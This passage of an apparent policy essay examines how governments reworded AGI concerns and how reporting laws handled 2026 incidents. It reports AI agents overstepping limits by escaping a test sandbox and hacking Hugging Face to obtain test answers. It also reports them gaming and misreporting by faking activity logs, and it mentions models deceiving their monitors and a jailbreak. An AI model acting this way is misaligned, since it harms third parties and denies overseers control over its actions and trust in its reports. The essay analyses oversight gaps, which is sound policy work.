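The ban does not cover private research unless Congress acts, but institutions that receive federal money must report such research. Purely computational work, including the design of a new biological agent, is also exempt unless it involves a foreign entity of concern or someone plans to make the agent. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that officials will monitor the use of AI in biology instead of banning it.

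One passage of the policy gives agencies 180 days to issue guidance, and another gives them 120. The shorter deadline passed on November 17. In late November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a page of regulatory updates, still advised institutions to watch for the guidance, and the projects NIH had already identified remained on hold.

### Comparison with AI categories

Legal categories for AI models can produce the same kind of dispute. The 2023 US order described a "dual-use foundation model" broadly but required reports only above a compute threshold. A company below the threshold could truthfully have said that it had no reportable model, even if critics were right that its model had dangerous abilities. The company could have supported its claim with a calculation, whereas NIH staff had to judge what they could "reasonably" anticipate. The "covered frontier model" in Order 14409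 is closer to the 2017 framework, because officials decide which models qualify and outsiders can't see the test. If a model that officials had left out later caused serious harm, saying that it was not a covered model would be as accurate as Fauci's answer in 2021, but probably no more convincing.

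## What experiments show about the effect of wording

In the climate and pathogen cases, officials changed their words while budgets and presidents were also changing, so it is hard to tell how much the words mattered. Experiments can isolate the effect of wording by giving randomly chosen groups the same information in different words. No published experiment appears to have compared "AGI" or "superintelligence" with "frontier AI" or "advanced AI" in this way. The nearest evidence comes from tests of milder words for violence and fraud, the two names for climate change, and various names for ordinary software.

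### Milder words for the same act

In *Controlling the narrative* (2021), Walker, Turpin and colleagues report four studies with 1,906 US residents. Participants read short statements about someone's actions, worded with either an agreeable or a disagreeable term. For example, Emily worked at "a meat processing plant" or at "a slaughterhouse". Participants judged the actions more favorably when the term was agreeable. They considered both kinds of statement largely truthful, and rated speakers who used either kind as more moral and trustworthy than liars. In Kara-Yakoubian's *Euphemistic language can sway opinions while avoiding the reputational costs* (2021), Walker explains that avoiding false claims may give a speaker "plausible deniability of dishonesty".

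In the fourth study, Walker and colleagues also gave some participants facts about the event. The choice of term then had less influence, but it still had some. If the same is true of AI, a label matters most in a press release or headline. It should matter less in a document such as the EU's Code of Practice, which describes loss of control in detail.

Milder terms have also changed how people judge serious wrongdoing. In experiments with 3,081 people, *Euphemism as a powerful framing device that influences moral judgments* (2025) found that softer labels made bribery and fraud seem less severe and left people less motivated to punish them. *‘Let's call a spade a spade, not a gardening tool’* used six scenarios about corporate responsibility and found that euphemisms made unethical practices more acceptable. Ohio University (2019) described five studies, one with a nationally representative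 sample of 1,050 people, in which everyone read the same account of an interrogation practice, headed either "torture" or "enhanced interrogation". The label affected support for the practice.

These experiments are a good guide to euphemism but a poor one to most of the rewording of AGI, because a euphemism for bribery still refers to bribery, while "frontier AI" and "AGI" can refer to different systems. Walker also pointed out that his participants read about fictional people and did not know who was speaking. Readers of a government paper know who wrote it and may discount its language accordingly.

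### "Global warming" against "climate change"

The best-known experiment on a political label is Schuldt, Konrath and Schwarz's *"Global Warming" or "Climate Change"?* (2011). In spring 2009, 2,267 US adults were asked whether either "global warming" or "climate change" was real. Among Republicans, 44.0 percent said "global warming" was real, compared with 60.2 percent for "climate change". Democrats hardly differed, at 86.9 and 86.4 percent. Schuldt and colleagues calculated that the gap between the parties was 42.9 points for "global warming" and 26.2 for "climate change". Among all respondents, according to The Psychologist, belief was 67.7 percent for "global warming" and 75.0 percent for "climate change".

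The 16-point difference among Republicans is large, but the two versions differed in more than the label. The "global warming" question was whether temperatures had been "going up", and the other was whether they had been "changing". Someone who thinks temperatures rise and fall naturally could consistently say no to the first and yes to the second, so some of the effect may come from asking about a weaker claim. A comparison of "AGI" with "advanced AI" would have the same problem, because an official who agrees to regulate advanced AI may not be thinking of machines that match human abilities.

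Later experiments with the two climate terms seem to have produced inconsistent results. Smithsonian Magazine's *Ordinary People Respond More Strongly to "Global Warming" Than to "Climate Change"* describes a nationally representative Yale survey of about 1,000 Americans, who tended to be more certain that the planet was warming when the question used "global warming". This is hard to reconcile with Schuldt and colleagues' result, although the two surveys did not measure quite the same thing. A milder term could persuade skeptics that a problem exists and still make everybody less worried about it. Frank Luntz had recommended "climate change" in order to reduce worry.

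### Ten names for one system

*Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues, 2022) tested ten terms that researchers use for software that makes or supports decisions. In the first study, each of 397 participants saw only one term, such as "artificial intelligence", "algorithm" or "sophisticated statistical model", and rated the software it referred to. Differences between the terms explained 44 percent of the variation in how familiar the software seemed, 18 percent in how competent it seemed, 14 percent each in how controllable and how humanlike it seemed, and 11 percent in how complex it seemed.

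Systems described as "artificial intelligence" seemed less controllable than those described as a "computer program", "computer" or "robot", and more humanlike than those described with most of the other terms. They also seemed more competent than those described as an "algorithm", "automated system" or "machine learning". The name alone can make a system seem more powerful and harder to control, at least when people know nothing else about it. This is relevant to the US order on "Super Intelligence", though nobody has tested whether "super" strengthens the effect.

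The terms changed some judgments, but they made no significant difference when participants rated whether the system would do better or worse than a human at 13 tasks, including medical diagnosis, weather forecasting and evaluating job interviews. This suggests that a grander name doesn't by itself convince people that a machine can match them, which matters for AGI because it is defined by comparison with people. But Langer and colleagues warned that the explicit comparison may have led participants to treat every term as simply "not a human".

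In the second study, 622 participants read about a system with one of six names, or a human manager, that either assigned maintenance work to a worker or evaluated his performance. Participants trusted an "algorithm" or a "sophisticated statistical model" more than "artificial intelligence" and thought its decisions were fairer. The study measured trust and fairness with one question each. The terms made no difference on a seven-question measure of whether the procedure was just.

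The effect also depended on the task. "Sophisticated statistical model" received the best ratings of any system for evaluating Chris and the worst for assigning him work. An agency therefore could not use these results to choose one name for AI that would be the most reassuring for every task. Most participants lived in the United Kingdom, each combination of name and task had only about 44 people, and the experiments took place before ChatGPT, when fewer people had used such systems.

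People also interpret familiar words in their own ways. In October 2025, Second Raven's *What Do People Really Think About AI?* asked 500 US adults whether products using AI have more benefits than drawbacks, then had an AI interviewer ask what they had been thinking about. Those who thought about their own daily experience gave almost the opposite answers from those who thought about society. This shows how two officials could agree on a sentence about "AI" with different things in mind, although the study was not a randomized test of wording.

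### Do warnings of extinction crowd out other harms?

Critics of concern about AGI often argue that talk of extinction draws attention from harms that AI already causes. If they are right, officials would have a good reason to avoid such talk. Hoes and Gilardi tested this argument in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), using three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. A control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten the headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they differed more in content than in tone.

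The existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. These are modest changes, about 6 or 7 percent of the distance from one end of the scale to the other. The effects on views of immediate harms were less consistent:

| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Change from control | Adjusted p-value |
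|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them, 1–5 | 1 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them, 1–5 | 3 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them, 1–10 | 3 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact if they occur, 1–10 | 2 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact if they occur, 1–10 | 3 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood within ten years, 1–10 | 2 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood within ten years, 1–10 | 3 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

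Only the fall of 0.42 in the second study supports the critics, and the larger third study did not replicate it. Hoes and Gilardi's title slightly overstates the finding, since the lack of a consistent effect in these studies doesn't prove that there is none. But a large distraction effect would probably have appeared somewhere in these results. Participants in every group remained more concerned about bias, misinformation and lost jobs than about catastrophe.

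However, these experiments measured only what individuals believe, and official bodies have limited budgets and agendas. A minister can worry about both extinction and biased software but have only enough staff to work on one. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the result leaves open whether such narratives affect funding, expertise and regulatory attention.

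### Which messages move people to act

Warnings of extinction may also fail to motivate many people. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, showed 1,063 US adults messages about AI four at a time and asked them to choose the most and least compelling in each set. The 18 messages covered six themes. Messages about jobs performed best and those about children also did very well, while existential risk came last overall. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, and appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. For those groups, the weapons framing that governments adopted may be more persuasive than the original concern.

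*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a forum post, reports a similar result from a British trial. In March 2026, Social Change Lab randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different harms from AI, then measured their willingness to act. Human extinction scored lowest, at 14 out of 100.

Trippenbach and colleagues want to mobilize the public to demand AI regulation, and they conclude that campaigners should talk about jobs and children. Their method only ranks messages against each other, so it can't show that the weakest message fails to persuade anyone. It also compares different subjects, not different wordings of the same subject. A campaign about jobs might produce a law on retraining workers that does nothing about loss of control.

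### Arguments about a race with China

*AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, part of a survey of Americans by the AI governance research group GovAI, tested three short news articles. One quoted a national security official and said the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China. Another quoted Elon Musk on the risk that an arms race could lead to a catastrophic war. The third gave the same warning but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people. A control group read no article.

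Only the Musk article had a clear effect, lowering agreement that America should invest more in military AI by 27 percent. The call to stay ahead of China had little effect. But everyone in the experiment, including the control group, had first read that an AI arms race was beginning. GovAI therefore measured the effect of a further argument on people who had already heard about the race, not the effect of the race framing itself. Oddly, the same warning about war worked with one quotation but not with the other, which is a reason to replicate the result before relying on it.

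Many respondents did not regard racing and cooperating as opposites. Support for more military investment was almost uncorrelated with support for cooperation (−0.05). More recent polling also suggests that the race argument has limits. Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that most of 2,702 registered US voters surveyed in April 2026 preferred stricter regulation even if the country might lose its lead as a result. That poll had no comparison group, so it can't show whether mentioning China reduced support for regulation. *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* describes a pilot with only 42 participants, in which reading about an AI-driven conflict raised people's estimates of the chance of US-Chinese cooperation by 5 to 7 points.

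### An experiment on legislators

*In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes the study closest to the officials who write AI policy. In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff and a think tank sent each of about 7,300 US state legislators one of six emails, chosen at random. Each email told a story, offered expert information, or only introduced the think tank, and emphasized either competition or ethics. The competition story was about the growing rivalry between the United States and China, and the ethics story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition.

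*Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* reports that, compared with the basic email, expert information raised engagement by 28 percent and stories raised it by 34 percent. Legislators of both parties engaged equally with emails about competition and emails about ethics, so an advocate who wanted their attention in 2021 did not need to mention a race.

However, "engagement" meant clicking a link or signing up for a webinar, and an aide could have done either. Engagement also doesn't imply agreement, and Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021) found that stories could undermine state legislators' support for childcare policies. Neither of Schiff and Schiff's themes concerned AGI or loss of control, and they sent the emails a year before ChatGPT made AI a common subject in politics.

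### From survey participants to officials

Most participants in these experiments were members of the public who made a quick judgment about something they had just read. Officials read several drafts, negotiate over individual words and answer to superiors who may have already chosen the term, so the experiments don't show how large the effect would be on them. The climate experiment, for example, doesn't show that replacing "AGI" would win over 16 percent more Republican senators.

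Labels matter more when readers have fewer details, and this is the finding most likely to apply to officials. A member of Congress who saw only the committee's new name had much less information than the negotiators who removed the definition of AGI from the 2026 defense act. Officials can also correct each other. Adam Zelizer, who briefed about 75 lawmakers on real bills in a field experiment, told the Niskanen Center that legislators take cues from their best-informed colleagues. One member who understands what "frontier AI" leaves out could reduce the term's effect on many others, though one who misunderstands it could spread the mistake.

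Walker found that people don't regard careful wording as dishonest. This is less likely to hold in politics, where opponents have a reason to attack such wording, as Senator Paul did when Anthony Fauci used "gain-of-function research" in a narrow sense.

We may also learn little about policy from the research on public messages, even if its results are correct. *Setting the Agenda for AI*, a dissertation on US AI policy, found that the public did not seem to play a key role in directing attention to AI's social and ethical effects or in shaping solutions. Experts mostly set the agenda. Trippenbach and colleagues hope to change that, but until someone does, the reactions of legislative staff and agency lawyers to "AGI" matter more than those of survey panels. Researchers could easily adapt Schiff and Schiff's email experiment to measure these reactions. They could send offices the same briefing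 on loss of control, under a title that uses either "AGI" or "advanced AI", and ask what action the recipients would support.

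## Whether rewording distorted the policies

Experiments that test how a label changes what readers think can't show whether it changed what companies had to do. The events of 2026 are better evidence of that. By then, governments had spent three years writing about advanced AI mostly without the word "AGI". That summer, AI agents began doing some of the things that people who fear AGI had predicted.

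One can test a policy by asking which of the four parts of the AGI concern (general capability, loss of control, the pace of change and irreversibility) its text covers, what duty it imposed, and whether that duty applied when something relevant happened. A policy that fails this test fell short of the concern, but the rewording may not be the reason. To blame the rewording, one has to show that the same politicians, under the same pressure and with the same legal powers, would probably have written a better duty if they had described the problem differently.

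### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack and had reduced some of their safeguards to get an accurate result. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, reconstructs what followed. Around July 9 the models escaped from their isolated test environment. Between July 11 and 13 they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, because they had inferred that it held the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack. OpenAI found evidence of the escape only on July 18 or 19, and announced it on July 21.

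Covino and colleagues call this the first known case in which an AI system, acting outside its developer's intentions, chose a target and carried out an attack from start to finish. The evaluator METR later found that roughly 700 agents had taken part, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*. Earlier accounts had suggested one or two. The damage was small. Hugging Face said the intruders had accessed five customer datasets.

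Jonathan Snow, a deputy director in the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under the state's SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. SB 53 was the obvious law to apply because it had been in force since January, covers companies as large as OpenAI, and mentions loss of control.

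According to the California State Assembly analysis of the bill, loss of control of a frontier model or theft of its weights, the numbers that make up the model, counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury. Another category covers harm from a catastrophic risk, but nothing at Hugging Face came close to the law's casualty or cost thresholds for such a risk.

The remaining category covers models that deceive their developers. Mission Local reports that the agents faked parts of their own activity logs, which sounds like deception. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. That is the easiest reading, but another is possible, because the exclusion is for tests designed to provoke deception and OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking.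 In KQED's words, the models "were not told to leave the building". An official who wanted a report could have argued that the exclusion did not apply, but would still have had to show that the deception materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

Federal law offered even less. Covino and colleagues found no federal requirement to report incidents involving models that a company uses only internally. On July 31, House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to request a briefing. Order 14409, which President Trump had signed in June, would not have helped them because officials had not finished its voluntary framework, and the order provides for access to models shortly before a developer shares them with "other trusted partners", not while the developer is testing them.

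The order also directs the attorney general to prioritize cases against "anyone who utilizes AI" to break into a computer. This approach works when a criminal sends an agent to steal data, but no person appears to have wanted the break-in at Hugging Face.

What the public learned therefore depended on what the two companies chose to reveal. OpenAI let METR and another research group, Redwood Research, investigate. Mission Local reports that their review covered only 18 days, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded.

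Australia waited much longer for news of another breach. In June an OpenAI agent got into a government portal for data from Medicare, the public health insurance system, but the government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Neither SB 53 nor Order 14409 gives a foreign government any right to be warned, so even if the breach had met California's injury threshold, OpenAI would have had to report it to an office in Sacramento, not to the Australian government.

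### A consumer law for a control problem

On November 16 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI without relying on the state's AI law. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the two legal grounds are the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance, which concerns interference with rights that a community shares.

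Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable", Huo (2026) reported for NPR (*California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). He alleges that OpenAI promised safety while developing models that "fail to follow instructions" and try to deceive the systems monitoring them. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appeared to single out one company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He told Boone (2026) that OpenAI had since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards (*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

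The complaint, as Xinhua summarizes it, alleges that OpenAI's agents escaped its control more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI told investigators about these cases but made only 27 of them public. If that is right, anyone relying on the company's announcements missed about two-thirds of the cases. Bonta's office had subpoenaed OpenAI on September 30, which neither METR nor the House Democrats who wrote to Altman had done.

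The complaint deals with loss of control more directly than any earlier official action, but it relies on laws that are not about AI. A judge can decide whether OpenAI misled or endangered people without deciding what a frontier model is. However, a lawsuit comes after the event and can take years. The civil penalty is $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, which is trivial for OpenAI unless the court counts a great many violations. The state also requests court orders and the surrender of profits, which matter more.

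### Two Anthropic models treated as exports

The strongest official action of the year came a month before the break-in and concerned a different company, Anthropic. On June 12 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to let any foreign national use its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that the government had never before enforced export controls on access to an AI model. The models were offline for 18 days, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026), and the public regained access to Fable 5 on June 30.

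The underlying worry was hacking. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had found a way around Fable's safeguards, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. But Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter contained no specific details, that the government had offered only verbal evidence, and that the technique had revealed a few minor flaws that other public models could also find.

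Commerce based the letter on a rule about military-intelligence uses, not on hacking or safeguards, according to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. The rule covers people from a short list of countries, including Russia and China, but Commerce applied it to all foreigners and did not explain which military-intelligence uses it feared. It is also unsettled whether a company "exports" anything when its model answers a foreigner's question. Giving a foreigner the model's weights probably counts, but Commerce has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. In January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

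Commerce reframed a concern about what a model could do as a concern about who was using it, and this changed the remedy. The order applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees, some of whom, Rozenshtein points out, might have been needed to fix the problem. American criminals were not covered, and lost access only because Anthropic could not tell its American customers from its foreign ones. Officials used export law because it let them act at once and they had no clear power to suspend a dangerous model as such, not because they were squeamish about AGI.

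Export law would have been a poor fit for the July break-in, because the agents attacked another company from their own developer's computers and no foreign customer was involved. No similar letter to OpenAI has become public.

Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* recounts that two days before the letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory independent testing in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Commerce acted only on cybersecurity.

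### Is it licensing?

Order 14409 disclaims any mandatory license for new AI models. Ten days after the president signed it, Commerce imposed a license requirement on Anthropic. Two weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners and said it did so at the government's request. Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had approved a wide release.

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that these steps amount to licensing that is "voluntary" in name only. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, also describes a de facto involuntary system. Axios' *AI+ Government* calls the government's case-by-case interventions a "shadow AI policy".

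The administration rejects this description. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports that a White House official told CNBC the administration does not approve private companies' releases. BGR Group, a lobbying firm, calls the voluntary framework "a workable starting point" in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). An article in Just Security argued that the president could not lawfully have created a permit system in the order anyway, because he cited no statute that allows one, and that the courts would have blocked it.

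The order's disclaimer is also narrower than either side tends to suggest. It states only that nothing "in this section" authorizes a licensing requirement. It does not limit any of the government's other powers, including export controls, so Commerce did not formally contradict the order.

"Licensing" is literally accurate in Anthropic's case, because the letter required a license. OpenAI received a request, but it had just seen what could happen to a competitor. "Voluntary" looks like a euphemism here. An ordinary licensing system, though, would at least have published standards. The Center for Data Innovation's *How Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (2026) notes that Anthropic and the government settled their dispute through private letters, and that nobody outside knows what triggered the action or what satisfied the officials. In mid-October, Conner's *The Many Open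 Questions* (2026) still listed which models the framework covers as a question without a public answer.

This secrecy has two drawbacks. The Center for American Progress worries about favoritism, since an administration could give one political party's committee early access to a powerful model and deny it to the other party's. The Center for Data Innovation worries that companies will become less open about vulnerabilities if they expect a recall in return. That would especially harm oversight of loss of control, because in 2026 officials learned about loss of control mostly from companies.

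### How six policies did in 2026

| Policy | Parts of the AGI concern in the text | Duty that resulted | In the events of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Order 14110 (2023) | General capability; active loss of control | Reports to Commerce on models above 10^26 operations | None; Trump had revoked it in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | General capability; loss of control; a little on pace, through models that train other models | Evaluations, risk reduction and reports of serious incidents | In force, but the Commission could not fine providers until August 2, 2026 |
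| California SB 53 | General capability; loss of control | Public risk plans; incident reports within 15 days | In force, but the state put the break-in below the reporting threshold |
| UK AI Security Institute | All four in its 2023 founding paper; loss of control missing from the 2025 list of examples | None for companies | Could study such incidents but not demand a report |
| US testing center (now CAISSI) | Part of loss of control in 2024; only weapons and hacking in 2025 | None for companies | Had voluntary testing agreements; its parent agency helped write guidance in October |
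| US Order 14409 (2026) | Hacking, one result of general capability | Voluntary access for up to 30 days | Framework unfinished in July; Commerce used export law against Anthropic |

Concern about loss of control appears in some form in five of the six policies, more than one might expect, though the American center later dropped it. Concerns about pace and irreversibility were kept much less often. The British founding paper is the only text in the table that deals with both, and it imposed no duty on any company.

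The European case is the hardest to judge. The AI Act defines a serious incident as one involving death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. Access to five datasets would probably qualify only under the last category, and only if the data were personal. One of the models involved was also unreleased, and the Act mainly regulates models on the European market. OpenAI might have been required to report the July break-in to EU regulators, but no one could be sure from the Act's text.

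SB 53's compute threshold almost certainly covered OpenAI's leading models, as intended. The law failed because its definition of an incident required someone to be hurt.

### The case that it was the only way in

Defenders of rewording can point to what governments built with it. In 2022 no government had a team that tested advanced AI models for dangerous abilities. Within a few years Britain and the United States both had one, with access to unreleased models, and Europe and California had laws that mention loss of control. California's legislature openly cited catastrophic risks, including loss of control, from "both malicious uses and malfunctions" in a passage quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The law also protects employees who disclose such dangers, even when the company has no duty to report them.

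Bolder proposals failed. SB 1047, an earlier California bill by the same senator, Scott Wiener, would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down. Eight members of Congress from the state wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's underlying concerns were "hypothetical", and some technology executives dismissed them as "science fiction". Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024 and signed the narrower SB 53 a year later. The bills that name superintelligence have not passed either. This evidence suggests that insisting on such explicit language would have produced no law.

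Even narrow measures can be extended later, because staff who can measure one dangerous ability can learn to measure others. An article in Just Security described the hacking benchmark in Order 14409 as the "scaffolding" that a mandatory system would need. It also criticized the administration for not making the review binding.

The best reply to this defense is SB 1047, which was already reworded to focus on AI that could cause mass death or cripple public infrastructure. Opponents called it science fiction anyway. SB 53, Wiener's second bill, left out the audits and the shutdown requirement, so it was signed because of its weaker duties rather than a milder vocabulary. Calling rewording "the only way in" is also too strong, because Congress passed section 1535 of the 2026 defense act, which mentions AGI four times. That section merely sets up a Pentagon committee, which again suggests that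 politicians object more to duties than to words.

The safeguards were real, but none clearly required OpenAI to tell a government about the July break-in. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying" with SB 53. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research group, concluded that voluntary reports from companies had "proven insufficient".

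### The case that it left loss of control without an owner

Each reworded concern went to an office that already handled that kind of problem. Hacking went to the National Security Agency, exports to Commerce, and weapons to the testing center. None of these offices is responsible for an AI system that leaves its test environment on its own initiative. When that happened, members of Congress wrote a letter, California's emergency office found that its law did not apply, and the state's lawyers turned to consumer protection. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED that if a foreign state had done the same thing, "we would likely call this a dangerous act of cyber-espionage", and that an indictment or sanctions would eventually follow.

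On this view, officials also lost the ability to learn from harmless escapes. If they had kept loss of control as a separate subject, they would have wanted to hear about every escape, because a small one shows that a larger one is possible. Under the weapons and catastrophe framings, an escape that hurts nobody doesn't count. The American center also became a less useful source of such information in June. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) reports that officials told the center that month to stop publishing, after more than 40 evaluations, while they set up the classified process under Order 14409. The Standing is an obscure outlet, but its account fits the Associated Press's later report that the center had stopped publishing research.

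Rivalry with China also appears to have weakened Order 14409. Trump was due to sign an earlier draft on May 21 but rejected it hours beforehand, then signed a weaker version in June. The Just Security article that praised the benchmark attributes the rejection to concerns that the order could slow American companies in their race with China.

Defenders of the official approach can fairly point out that the first serious loss of control was a hack, so the cyber agencies had prepared for something close to the right problem. The agencies also adapted their vocabulary quickly. By October, NIST and two security agencies had issued guidance that defined "SI control incidents", in which agents act without instructions. The wording may also have little to do with why no agency was responsible for the problem. Congress has not given any federal agency the power to demand reports about models inside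 a company, and an "AGI Safety Agency" without that power could also only have asked Altman for information.

This reply is convincing about legal powers but less so about information. The October guidance shows that officials could describe loss of control in plain, usable terms once they had a reason to. With little effort, they could have written the same definition in 2023, when the Biden order and the Bletchley Declaration both mentioned the problem, and asked companies to use it in voluntary reports.

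### The case that it improved a vague idea

People who doubt that AGI is a useful concept see the rewording as ordinary editing. In their view, lawmakers turned a frightening idea with no agreed definition into questions that someone could answer, such as how many computing operations a company used or whether a model can write an attack. If SB 53 had applied only to AGI, OpenAI could have replied in July that GPT-5.6 was not AGI, and the two sides would still be arguing about it. Bonta's lawsuit does not depend on whether GPT-5.6 is AGI.

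Doubters can also say that the events were less exotic than the concerns about AGI. The agents were trying to cheat on a test and took no steps to seize power, Hugging Face stopped them, and OpenAI repaired its systems afterwards. Representative Ro Khanna, who opposed SB 1047 and told Mission Local that he did not regret it, now wants a federal institute to regulate reinforcement learning, the training method he blames for the break-in. Reinforcement learning is a narrower target for regulation than AGI, and perhaps a better one.

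Ordinary safety language can also be demanding. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who takes AI risk seriously, compared OpenAI to a food company linked to an outbreak of illness. The food company removed its lettuce indefinitely while the authorities investigated, even before they had confirmed that the lettuce was the source. Calvin complained that OpenAI could not promise that its models would never repeat what they had done. Regulators who treated AI like food might have been stricter than those who treated it as a frontier technology.

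A precise rule can still cover the wrong thing. The phrase "death or bodily injury" is far clearer than "loss of control", but it made SB 53 useless in July. Some rewordings did not make the idea more precise either. Order 14409 replaced a vague public concept with a secret test, which is no improvement for outsiders. The people who held the vague idea also made the better forecast, predicting in 2024 that models would escape their developers' control when critics called this hypothetical. Wiener now says that "we were right, and the critics were wrong". He was running for Congress when he said it, and one break-in does not vindicate predictions of extinction, but he is correct about the narrower prediction that models would escape control.

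The doubters are right that "AGI" would have been a bad legal trigger, and governments were sensible to avoid using it as one. They are less convincing about how a law describes its purpose. A law can use a measurable trigger and still state that lawmakers fear a machine that nobody can correct. Readers can then judge whether the trigger serves that purpose.

### Elections, lobbying and missing powers

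Much of what went wrong in 2026 would have gone wrong whatever words governments had used. Order 14110 ended because Trump won an election after campaigning on repealing what he called "Joe Biden's dangerous Executive Order that hinders AI Innovation", and it is hard to imagine different wording saving it. The order would not have prevented the break-in, but Commerce could have used its reporting rule, once finished, to regularly ask OpenAI about its security and test results.

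Lobbying explains most of the weakness of SB 53. KQED reports that Wiener softened the bill to overcome resistance from industry, and OpenAI's leaders had opposed SB 1047. But Newsom said he vetoed SB 1047 because a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give people "a false sense of security". This is a real objection to compute thresholds, but it cannot have been decisive, since the next year he signed SB 53, which has both a compute threshold and a revenue threshold.

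OpenAI changed its position after the break-in. On August 3, Hugging Face's chief executive called for a law requiring AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents. OpenAI called for stronger rules 18 days later, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, and Chris Lehane, an OpenAI executive, wants a national law with a mechanism for pausing development. The company had another reason to take the subject seriously. Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused some internal work on its next model, Astra, after the model reached the company's own threshold for dangerous hacking ability. If lobbying weakened the law in 2025, a change in what the largest companies want could strengthen it without a change in vocabulary.

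Weak legal powers explain both the export controls and the voluntary nature of Order 14409. The Congressional Research Service warned in July that the voluntary review would have gaps if major developers declined to take part. The British institute kept working on loss of control while the American one no longer listed it as a risk, but neither could have compelled OpenAI to report anything, which also limits what one can conclude from the two institutes.

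The order's narrow focus on hacking can be explained by officials responding to an immediate danger, rather than by euphemism. According to the Center for American Progress, they began work on the order after Anthropic announced in April that its Mythos model had exceptional hacking abilities.

Wording deserves more of the blame in some cases. In 2025, only a year before the events of summer 2026, Commerce limited its center's remit to "demonstrable" risks, which by definition excluded most dangers that had not yet happened. Opponents of the May draft used race language to make an argument that the president accepted, but companies that dislike regulation use the same language, so its effect is hard to separate from that of lobbying.

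The third is the injury requirement in SB 53. Lawmakers who start from the fear of extinction and look for a version they can prove are likely to arrive at a number of deaths. If they had started from the idea of AI acting outside its operator's control, they would more likely have counted the escape itself, as the October guidance does. Industry pressure may well have produced the same clause, but a different description of the problem could plausibly have led to a different duty, at little extra cost to companies.

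Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act, now in Congress, would require developers of the most advanced models to tell the Commerce Department about any dangerous capability, security breach or safety incident within seven days, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. For the most serious incidents, the department would have 48 hours to notify Congress. On a plain reading, the bill would cover both the Hugging Face break-in and the breach in Australia. Because events trigger the reporting, nobody would need to define AGI to apply the law, so the habit of avoiding the term can't explain why Congress had not passed one like it before July.
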